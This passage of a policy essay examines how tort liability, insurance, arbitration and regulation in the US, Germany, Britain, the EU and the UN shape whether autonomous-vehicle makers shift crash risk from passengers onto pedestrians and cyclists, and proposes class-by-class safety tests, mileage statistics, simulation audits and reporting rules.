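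The plaintiffs' lawyer, quoted by CBT News, said the case was "not an indictment of autonomous vehicles as a whole". A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but this one shows that jurors may award very large damages for a stranger's death even when they mainly blame someone other than the manufacturer. An autonomous vehicle has no driver to take 67 percent of the blame, so if a jury found the vehicle defective and nobody else at fault, the manufacturer would owe the full $59 million for the same death.

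### From one award to the firm's weight

If the firm in the earlier model had to pay $19.5 million for every third-party death and nothing for passenger deaths, the weight it puts on a third party would rise from 2/13 to 19.5/13, or 1.5. It would then protect people outside the car slightly too much. If it also had to pay $19.5 million for each passenger death, the weight would be 19.5/32.5, or 0.6. In the overtaking example, a firm that paid nothing for passenger deaths would choose the wider pass, because each cyclist's death would cost it more than the $6.5 million threshold. The conclusion would also hold under Tesla's fallback request, which would cut the compensatory damages nearly in half but still leave about $18 million for Benavides's death.

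But a firm responds to the payment it expects, and Fortune reports that many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial. If one death in ten costs the firm $19.5 million and the others cost $2 million each, the average is $3.75 million. That gives a weight of 0.29, and the firm goes back to passing close. It would choose the wider pass only if more than about a quarter of deaths led to the larger payment.

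In many places, damages for a death depend heavily on the income the victim would have provided, which lowers the average payout. A retired pedestrian's family, for example, may receive far less than the value of a statistical life. A small manufacturer may also lack the insurance and assets to pay a large judgment.

Getting evidence is another obstacle, because the company usually holds the records of what its software detected. In an interview transcript attached to Tesla's motion, Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, said that Tesla had deleted crash data, that a forensic specialist had recovered it, and that it showed the car had detected the end of the road several seconds ahead. Tesla replies that the judge rejected the accusation of bad faith. Whether or not Tesla acted in bad faith, the plaintiffs needed a specialist to get the data, and many families could not afford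 one.

Private settlements cost the company money, but they also hide patterns across crashes from the families of later victims. A lawyer who sees only one crash can't tell whether the same design has killed people elsewhere. Uber settled with relatives of Elaine Herzberg within two weeks of her death in Tempe and did not disclose the amount.

Punitive damages work in the opposite direction, and they could matter most to a company that deliberately put its passengers first. Florida reserves them for conduct that shows a reckless disregard for human life. In a 1978 case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages after seeing evidence that Ford had weighed the cost of safety improvements against lives. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. A planner with a written weight of 2/13 for pedestrians would give a plaintiff's lawyer similar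 evidence. A learned planner that behaved the same way might leave no such record, so fear of punitive damages could change how a company builds its software without making anyone safer.

Companies may also fear jury awards more than the average payment would justify. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, conclude that manufacturers are right to worry and call this worry one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. The Chamber of Commerce describes large awards as an "innovation tax" that will keep life-saving products off the market.

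A predictable payment would be much less of an obstacle than a rare, enormous award, which is harder to plan for and gives engineers little guidance about which change to make. The rate for human drivers in the IIHS study was 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If each crash caused one death and cost $13 million, full payment would come to about 29 cents a mile. A vehicle with 80 percent fewer fatal crashes would owe about 6 cents a mile. That would not stop a robotaxi company from operating, and it would give the safer company an advantage.

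### What insurers can see

If an insurer pays the damages, an additional death affects the company mainly through its premiums. Shavell expects this to preserve the incentive to prevent harm, because insurers can observe how far a vehicle travels and how risky each mile is. Insurers don't yet have enough data to do this for autonomous vehicles. The Swiss Re study of Waymo's insurance claims was based on nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). With only two injury claims, the true injury claim rate could easily be three times the observed rate.

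Insurers deal with sparse data by combining a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. The weight they give the customer's own record, called its credibility, rises with the amount of experience. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, Jang estimates credibility weights between 0.12 and 0.46 for the individual cities' records. Under Jang's formula, if crashes in one city doubled from the average rate, the insurer's estimate for that city would rise by only about 9 to 38 percent.

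A change that endangered only cyclists would be even harder to notice, since cyclists were involved in just 9 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes up to June 2026. Each software release may also change the risk, which makes older claims a less reliable guide. Until fleets are much larger, an insurer is unlikely to charge more for software that passes cyclists too closely. A company that covers its own losses would at least pay for each injury directly.

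### Passengers may have signed away their right to a jury

People outside the car have one legal advantage over passengers because they haven't agreed to the company's terms. Ride companies often require customers to accept arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the claim instead of a jury. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple injured in an Uber to arbitration because of terms accepted on the wife's phone, apparently when their daughter was ordering food. A pedestrian hit by the same car could have taken Uber to court.

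Arbitration might therefore make a passenger's death cheaper for the company than a stranger's. If a third party's family and a passenger's family would each receive $10 million, the firm's weight on a third party is 10/23, or 0.43. If arbitration reduces the payment to the passenger's family to $500,000, the weight rises to 10/13.5, or 0.74. It rises much further if riders can't tell which service is safer. With V at $1.3 million, as in the earlier case where buyers paid for a tenth of the safety they received, the weight is 10/1.8, or about 5.6, which would give the firm a strong reason to protect strangers at its passengers' expense.

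Some older rules favour passengers instead. In California, a business that carries people for payment must use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety, but it generally owes other road users only reasonable care. Courts have not settled how far this rule applies to robotaxis, but a company might cite it to defend a design that puts passengers first.

### Germany, Britain and the new EU directive

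American states mostly apply their ordinary rules on negligence and defective products to autonomous vehicles. Germany and Great Britain make it easier for an injured pedestrian to get compensation.

| | Who pays an injured pedestrian | Must the pedestrian prove fault or a defect? | If the pedestrian was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The company or another party at fault | Usually | A deduction, or in some states nothing |
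| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, through an insurer | No | A deduction, but normally none for children under ten |
| Great Britain | The vehicle's insurer | No, if the vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident | A deduction |

In German law, a vehicle's keeper is the person or company that runs it for its own use. The keeper is strictly liable for injuries and deaths caused by an autonomous driving function, up to €10 million per accident. This limit doesn't apply if the victim proves fault. A robotaxi operator is the keeper of its fleet, so it bears this liability directly. The keeper of a privately owned car is usually the owner, who has no influence over the software. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first and lets it claim the money back from whoever else is liable, such as the manufacturer. In both countries, a pedestrian can receive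 full compensation while the company that designed the car pays nothing, unless an insurer successfully pursues it.

Compensation for a death is also far below American jury awards. German courts often award each close relative around €10,000 for grief, and the fixed sum for bereavement in England and Wales is around £15,000. Families can also claim funeral costs and lost financial support, but they can claim little for the death of a pensioner with no dependants. If such a death cost the firm in the model $100,000, the firm would put a weight of less than 0.01 on that pensioner. Strict liability would make the firm almost certain to pay, but so small a payment would give it little reason to prevent the death.

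The EU's new product liability directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. It treats software as a product, and manufacturers remain liable for defects introduced by updates they control. They can't limit this liability by contract, so a passenger's agreement to the terms of a ride would not weaken a claim.

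The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, which suits pedestrians better than Florida's standard, which is based on what an ordinary consumer expects.

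In the EU, the family of a cyclist killed by an autonomous car could ask for the software's records and argue that the public is entitled to expect a car to leave cyclists more room. They would still have to prove a defect, or provide enough evidence for a court to presume one, and the court could reduce their damages if the victim was careless. The amount of compensation would still depend on national law. In Germany, a manufacturer that lost such a case might owe a pensioner's children little more than funeral costs and about €10,000 each.

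## Which rules could stop manufacturers from shifting risk?

Courts award damages only after somebody has been hurt, and in some countries a company pays very little for a pensioner's death. Approval rules let a regulator keep a vehicle off the road before it hurts anyone, without putting a price on its possible victims. Some existing rules forbid software to rank people by age or sex, but they don't stop it from ranking passengers above everyone else.

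### The German ethics code and the act that followed

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister in 2016, published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the 14-member group, which included a Catholic bishop, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. The ninth rule prohibits software from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids people who take part in creating "mobility risks" from sacrificing those who don't.

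The second prohibition does not rule out all passenger-first design. A pedestrian on the pavement is clearly uninvolved in creating mobility risks, but the rule may not protect the driver of another car, who also creates them, or a cyclist, who arguably does. The word "sacrifice" also fits the tunnel dilemma better than it fits a fleet that passes cyclists half a metre closer. The commission added that nobody has a duty to give up their own life for others, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people.

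Its discussion of statistical risk is stricter. The commission wrote that software that minimises the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The software would then have been in everyone's interest before anyone knew who would be hurt, as with a compulsory vaccine that harms a few people. In the invented city, design A meets this condition because it halves deaths both in vehicles and on foot or bicycle. Design B fails it, although it kills five fewer people a year. But the code's second rule requires only that automated driving do less harm overall than human driving, and even design C meets that requirement.

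The code is only advisory, but Germany's act on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, made part of it binding. When a car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the act bars any further weighting by personal characteristics. A planner that gave everyone outside the car a weight of 2/13 could comply, because it would treat a child and a pensioner on the pavement alike. It would value either of them 6.5 times as highly once they got in, but being a passenger is hardly a personal characteristic, since it changes whenever someone gets in or out. The act did not adopt the code's sentence about uninvolved people.

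### The EU closes this gap, mostly on paper

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains nearly the same ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. Under its next line, the protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of human life inside it. Of the binding rules discussed here, this one addresses passenger-first design most directly.

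However, the line appears among the requirements for emergencies, and a fleet may habitually pass too close to cyclists without ever registering one. For ordinary driving, the regulation requires "appropriate distances" from others and gives human life the highest priority, without specifying whose life. The authorities can test any requirement, but none of the minimum test scenarios involves a trade-off between protecting passengers and protecting people outside the vehicle.

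The scenarios do protect pedestrians and cyclists in other ways. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at an adult's pace, or a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If the person steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

One formula even contains an explicit trade-off between people inside and outside. It gives the shortest warning, in seconds before impact, with which the vehicle must still avoid somebody who moves into its lane:

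v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed, β the hardest braking expected, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles β is 6 m/s². A shuttle bus with standing passengers would throw them to the floor at that rate, so when another vehicle cuts in, the regulation assumes only 2.4 m/s². At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the bus must avoid the collision only if it has 3.63 seconds' warning, while an ordinary car must do so with 1.64. But if a pedestrian or cyclist is in the way, the regulation expects 6 m/s² from the bus too. EU officials have thus already decided that standing passengers should risk a fall to spare a pedestrian, and put the decision in a form that a laboratory can test.

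The overall safety standard is weaker because it compares the total risk to occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle, so design C would pass. A footnote gives an indicative target for new systems of one death per ten million hours of operation, which is 3.3 deaths per billion miles at an average of 30 mph. American drivers kill about 2.2 pedestrians per billion miles, so a fleet could meet the target while killing pedestrians 50% more often than they do, provided it killed nobody else.

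The 2020 expert report by Bonnefon and colleagues would let vehicles give cyclists extra space, but it is still advice. The regulation states only that a vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions "should" take road users' vulnerability into account.

### Britain, the United Nations and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles, which ministers must consider when they decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The sixth of the ten draft principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) is that vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. It would cover design C, under which pedestrian and cyclist deaths rise by a tenth, only if a regulator considered that rise disproportionate. The word "disproportionate" is unfortunate, because elsewhere in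 the document the government takes the firmer view that better overall safety should not come at any group's expense. Deleting the word would turn the principle into a ban on absolute risk shifts.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) describes two legal versions. UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise one another's approvals, while a parallel technical regulation leaves each country to write the requirements into its own law. Both apply the standard of a competent and careful human driver. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, vehicles also must not create unreasonable risk for occupants or other road users. Neither requirement specifies how to divide the remaining risk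 between those two groups.

Manufacturers have to use a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than a fixed set of tests to show that they meet the UN standard (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). A draft amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them explain how they apply the careful-driver standard, without presuming that any approach is better than another. A company could therefore use its total crash rate to argue that it meets the standard, unless a national authority asked for more.

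The United States has no federal standard for how driving software must behave. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet equipment standards, and vehicles without features such as a steering wheel need an exemption. Bode (2026) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received a two-year exemption in the summer and that NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercab, which Tesla deployed without going through the same process. In January NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN rule to help decide the American position. In July the agency announced that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles (Tsipursky, 2026, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*).

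California goes further than the federal government in some respects. Companies need state permits to test driverless cars and to carry paying passengers. IIHS notes that since 2014, companies testing on public roads have had to report crashes with any property damage. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. These powers don't address a car that obeys the law but gives extra weight to its passengers' safety.

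| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Is extra weight for passengers allowed? | Is design C allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics code | Advice | Not at the expense of the uninvolved | Unclear: total harm falls, but not equally |
| German act | In force | The act doesn't forbid it | The act doesn't forbid it |
| EU approval regulation | In force for limited uses | Not in emergencies | Yes, on total risk |
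| EU expert report | Advice | It would favour vulnerable users instead | No |
| British safety principles | Draft; consultation closed on 9 September | Not mentioned | Only if the increase counts as proportionate |
| UN regulation | Adopted; due in force in early 2027 | The general standard doesn't settle it | Depends on the safety case |
| US federal rules | Performance standards in preparation | No rule | No rule |
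| California | Permits and reporting in force | No rule | No rule |

### Would one compulsory setting be enough?

Gogoll and Müller argue that selfish settings create a prisoner's dilemma, and conclude that the state should require every car to use the same setting, one that minimises total harm. This would remove both the temptation to choose a selfish setting and a company's excuse that it has to match competitors that put passengers first.

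A regulator could check such a setting by reading the planner's weights, if the planner has any. But equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment. In the earlier cyclist example, an impartial planner compares 480 units of harm from the close pass with 100 from the wide one. Suppose the company's harm model rated the cyclist's injury at 0.12 instead of 0.6. The close pass would then score 96, and the planner would choose it even though every weight was still 1. A company could get the same result by underestimating the chance of a collision, or by assigning a large penalty to the passengers' delay.

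Even if manufacturers complied honestly, a setting that minimises total deaths would lead to design B, not A. Anyone mainly concerned about people who never ride in cars therefore needs a rule about how risk is divided, as well as about the total.

A ceiling on the risk to any one person would provide part of such a rule, because a company could not then offset danger to a cyclist by saving its passengers time. The number is hard to choose. Even a limit of 1 in 10 million per manoeuvre would allow the close pass in the example of the fleet that overtakes cyclists, which had a 3 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist. A bicycle commuter overtaken at this distance 5,000 times a year would face a yearly risk of death of 150 in a million from these passes, more than the average resident of the invented city faces from all traffic.

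No car can detect how many others have already overtaken the same cyclist, so the regulator would have to set a very low risk limit for each pass. But Geisslinger found that tightening the limit raised total harm in simulation, so a stricter limit is not always safer. The risk estimates would still come from the company's own software. A minimum passing distance is cruder but much easier to check from the roadside. German traffic law already requires drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere.

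### A separate test for each kind of road user

Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Tesla's safety figures, argues that a vehicle isn't acceptably safe if it transfers risk onto vulnerable road users, even if total harm falls. A class-by-class test would make this a requirement. The fleet's rate of harm would have to be no higher than that of human drivers for each group separately: pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, people in other vehicles and passengers. Design C fails because more pedestrians and cyclists die than today. Design B passes despite its relative shift in risk, because the test detects only absolute shifts.

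A similar proposal divides the results by driving conditions instead. *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Conner, 2026) sets out the "Gain & Guard Rule" for the campaign group Families for Safe Streets. Autonomous vehicles would have to be ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any setting for which they are approved, such as night driving or freeways. This would stop a company from offsetting a poor safety record in the rain with a very good one on freeways. It wouldn't stop the company from endangering cyclists in every setting, provided other people gained enough.

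The tenfold requirement gives large groups some protection anyway. In 2023 about 40,900 people died on American roads, including 7,314 pedestrians and 1,166 cyclists. A 90 percent cut would leave about 4,090 deaths in total, so pedestrian deaths would have to fall, but cyclist deaths could in theory more than triple. Small groups therefore most need a separate test, though such a test also takes longest for them.

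### How far would a fleet have to drive?

Human drivers in the US covered about 3.25 trillion miles in 2023, so they killed about 2.2 pedestrians per billion miles. If a fleet has the same rate, r, the chance that it kills no pedestrian in M miles is

e^(−rM).

For 95 percent confidence, a regulator has to make the test long enough that a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass by luck at most one time in twenty. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives M = 3.0 / r, or about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death. Each death increases the required distance.

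| Pedestrian deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per billion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 billion |
| 1 | 2.2 billion |
| 2 | 2.9 billion |
| 3 | 3.5 billion |

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, average American drivers would be expected to kill 0.6 pedestrians, and would have a 55 percent chance of killing none. A record of no pedestrian deaths would therefore be almost no evidence that Waymo's cars are safer for pedestrians than the average driver. Over 1.4 billion miles, average drivers would have only about a 5 percent chance of killing no pedestrians, but at 4 million miles a week Waymo would need about five more years to drive that far.

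A fleet whose cars killed 80 percent fewer pedestrians than human drivers would still have a 45 percent chance of killing at least one in 1.4 billion miles, and so failing the test. The same fleet would have an 87 percent chance of passing a test that allowed two deaths in 2.9 billion miles. The regulator has to fix the distance in advance, because a company that is allowed to keep driving until its figures look good has more than one chance to pass by luck.

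Human drivers kill about 0.36 cyclists per billion miles. The fleet would have to drive more than 8 billion miles without killing one, which would take 40 years at 4 million miles a week.

The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for most fleets, because it combines freeways, where few people walk, with city streets, where many do. Suppose human drivers in one city kill 5 pedestrians per billion miles on ordinary streets and almost none on freeways. A fleet that was no safer on those streets but did 60 percent of its driving on freeways would average 2 per billion and beat the national rate. A test against the rate for the city's ordinary streets would need only 600 million miles on them. The British draft would lengthen a test by comparing vehicles with drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. If such drivers killed half as many pedestrians per mile as the average,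 the distance required of a fleet without a death would double to 2.7 billion miles.

The UK government decided against numerical targets partly for this reason. It expects the first British deployments to be too small to produce statistically significant results, and notes that collision figures arrive only after a vehicle has been authorised. It proposes instead to judge how a vehicle drives, much as a driving examiner does.

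### What injuries can show sooner

Injuries are far more common than deaths. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet could show that its rate is lower by driving just 9 million miles without such a crash. To beat the lower human rate in the IIHS study, 0.08 police-reported crashes with pedestrians per million miles, it would need 37 million miles without a pedestrian crash.

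Waymo has driven enough miles to take this version of the test. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles, so with 95 percent confidence the true rate is below about 0.05 per million miles, which passes on either benchmark. For cyclists, with 9 injury crashes, the upper limit is 0.058, far below Waymo's benchmark of 0.24 but slightly above the IIHS rate of 0.05. Similarly, for motorcyclists, Waymo clearly passes on its own benchmark and narrowly fails on the IIHS one. For cyclists, the choice of benchmark currently matters more than another 50 million miles of driving would, so a regulator should settle on one benchmark before any company takes the test.

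Injury counts can be misleading if the severity of injuries changes. A fleet of tall, heavy vehicles might hit fewer people than human drivers do but kill a larger share of the people it hits. A regulator could partly correct for this by recording the impact speed and the shape of the vehicle's front end, and using them to estimate the chance of death in each crash.

Software updates are also a problem because a new release might treat cyclists differently from the last. A release that Waymo used for eight weeks would cover about 32 million miles, too few to pass even the pedestrian injury test using the IIHS rate. Regulators can't wait for enough people to get hurt to judge each release, so they will have to compare releases in simulation and use road data to check whether the simulator is accurate. EU approval rules already require manufacturers to document their simulators' limits and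 validate the simulators against real measurements, and the authorities may run their own physical tests.

A company could try to pass a class-by-class test by defining the classes in its favor. If "pedestrian" covers everyone on foot, good results for adults can hide poor ones for children. Injuries per mile can also fall while total injuries rise. If cheap robotaxis cut pedestrian injuries per mile by 30 percent but increased total driving by 50 percent, pedestrian injuries would rise by 5 percent. A city should therefore also look at injuries per year, including those involving empty robotaxis.

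### Swapping the passenger and the pedestrian

An auditor can use simulation to test directly for passenger-first weighting, without waiting for crashes. The auditor builds pairs of scenes that differ only in who bears the greater harm. In the first scene of the pair below, swerving left towards a barrier would cause the passenger 60 units of expected harm, and swerving right would cause a pedestrian 90. In the second scene, the auditor swaps the numbers by changing the likely speed and angle of each impact.

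| | Left: harm to passenger | Right: harm to pedestrian | Impartial planner | Planner that counts the pedestrian half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | 60 | 90 | Left | Right |
| Scene 2 | 90 | 60 | Right | Right |

The impartial planner changes direction when the harms are swapped, while the other protects its passenger both times. This pair detects any planner that gives the pedestrian a weight below two-thirds (60/90). A planner with a weight of 0.8 would pass, but a pair with harms of 95 and 100 would catch it. Harm estimates aren't accurate enough for a single close pair to prove anything, so an auditor would run thousands and check whether the errors consistently favoured the passenger. Delay and discomfort must be the same on both paths, or the planner may be choosing the quicker one.

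If the software fails, a second run can help find the cause. The auditor bypasses the sensors and prediction network and gives the planner the true position and future path of everyone in the scene. If the preference for passengers disappears, the company has a detection or prediction problem. If it remains, the planner gives too little weight to the safety of people outside the car. Both problems need fixing, but only the second suggests a passenger-first design. Some newer systems use a single neural network from camera image to steering command, so the auditor has nowhere to insert the true positions and can only test the whole system with simulated sensor data.

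The obvious way for a manufacturer to cheat is to program its vehicles to recognise the test and behave differently during it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Auditors could make this harder by taking test scenes from recorded traffic and keeping them secret. They also need to know that vehicles on the road run the same software they tested. The EU already requires each approved version to have an identification number, and requires vehicles to record which version was running whenever they have a collision or start an emergency manoeuvre.

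Like the earlier test with gradually rising danger, this audit doesn't require anyone to interpret a neural network's weights, which largely answers the objection that nobody can regulate the values inside one. Tsipursky similarly argues that, for emergencies and unusual road conditions, regulators don't need every line of code as long as manufacturers demonstrate how the vehicle behaves when ordinary rules conflict with the safety of people outside it.

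However, an audit covers only the scenes that somebody thought to include. Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's previous positions each time it reclassified her, and an audit would have missed this unless an auditor had happened to simulate a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

### Publishing weights and counting injuries

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving said that guidance on programming these vehicles should be as transparent as possible and that an independent body should review it. Publishing a planner's weights would go further, and would at least expose a company whose weights explicitly discounted harm to people outside the vehicle. But as the example with the understated injury shows, the weights mean little without the harm model, and a company with a learned planner might have no such weights to publish. The public would learn more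 from the results of the swapped scenes. A company could report, for instance, that its current software counts harm to a pedestrian as between 0.9 and 1.1 times as important as harm to a passenger.

Reporting rules would not stop a risk shift by themselves, but the class-by-class test is impossible without them. American companies still don't have to report their mileage. In March NHTSA (2026) asked the White House budget office to extend the federal crash-reporting requirement for three years, in a version streamlined to reduce the burden on companies, and it repeated the request later in the year after receiving 14 comments. Fewer trivial reports would help researchers, but the streamlined requirement still wouldn't give them mileage data.

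In the EU, by contrast, manufacturers must report the rate of safety-related events, per hour or per kilometre, to the authorities every year. They must also report any collision in which somebody needs medical treatment. But the annual figures can group all kinds of road user together, and the rules provide for sharing them among authorities but not for publishing them.

A useful report would fit on a short form. Each month, a company would report its mileage by city, road type and software version, listing empty miles separately. For each injured person, it would report the severity of the injury, the speed of impact and whether the person was a passenger, pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or occupant of another vehicle. The cars already record most of this. Companies may object that monthly mileage reveals their expansion plans, so a regulator could delay publishing it by a few months.

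Near misses would add much more data. Manufacturers could report how often their cars came within a metre of a cyclist, and a regulator could see within days whether a software update had changed that number. The manufacturer controls these measurements, so inspectors would need to compare samples with footage from roadside cameras. They could check the injury reports against police and hospital records, and omissions such as Cruise's could carry heavy penalties.

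### Delay, and rules that age badly

The strongest objection to all these rules is that they could lead to more deaths by keeping safer vehicles off the road. In the US, crashes involving human drivers kill about 12.6 people per billion miles. If an autonomous fleet would cut that by 80 percent, every billion miles of its driving that a regulator delays would mean about ten more deaths. Requiring 1.4 billion miles before approval would also be self-defeating, because a company would need permission to drive that far.

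Regulators should let a manufacturer's fleet grow as the evidence of its safety grows. They could start with track tests and swapped scenes, allow a few hundred vehicles until injury figures are available, and then raise the limit in steps. Death figures would remain a check on the largest fleets. The EU already has something like a first step, since manufacturers may register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit, but only for cars that park themselves. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year and none left service, a manufacturer that registered the maximum for one type every year would pass 1.4 billion miles in its sixth year. That is slow for a fleet that has already shown good injury results, so a fixed cap is worse than one that rises when a company passes the checks at each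 step.

The UK government also expects that standards stricter than careful and competent driving would delay deployment and its safety benefits. Most of the measures here should cause little delay. A set of simulations takes days to run, and counting miles takes no extra time. A test of injuries to each class of road user would hold back a fleet only if it was worse for some group, or if it was too small to show whether it was. A fleet that was too small could keep operating at its present size.

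Fixed rules can also keep poor designs in use. A car can meet the EU requirement for a hidden pedestrian and still approach a row of parked vans at 50 km/h and hit a child at 30 km/h. Slowing down earlier would be better, but the regulation requires anticipation only in general terms, and a company under pressure will work towards the numerical requirement. A compulsory passing distance could likewise send cars into the path of oncoming traffic unless the rule also required them to wait when there is no room.

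The UN's safety cases avoid this problem by letting each manufacturer choose its own methods, but this makes companies harder to compare and gives them more freedom to choose flattering measures. Countries can combine the two approaches. During negotiations on the draft, China's representative described national rules based on the UN text with more detailed provisions, according to the session notes in UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

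A human benchmark will also become too easy. Once most vehicles are much safer than human drivers are today, a company could let cyclists' safety decline substantially and still pass. Conner wants the requirement to rise over time, from ten times safer than human drivers towards a hundred. Another option is to replace the human benchmark with the best record of any company operating on similar streets, and give the others two years to match it. The test could then detect relative risk shifts, because a competitor's better record would show that a better design was available.

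Regulators would apply that benchmark more fairly by comparing each design with one whole design at a time. Suppose one company in the invented city sold design A and another sold B. The best record for people in vehicles would be B's 10 deaths, and the best for pedestrians and cyclists would be A's 20. A company that had to match both records would need a design with 30 deaths in total, which nobody has built. But the seller of B should have to explain why it doesn't switch to D, which kills no more people in total and protects pedestrians and cyclists as well as A does.
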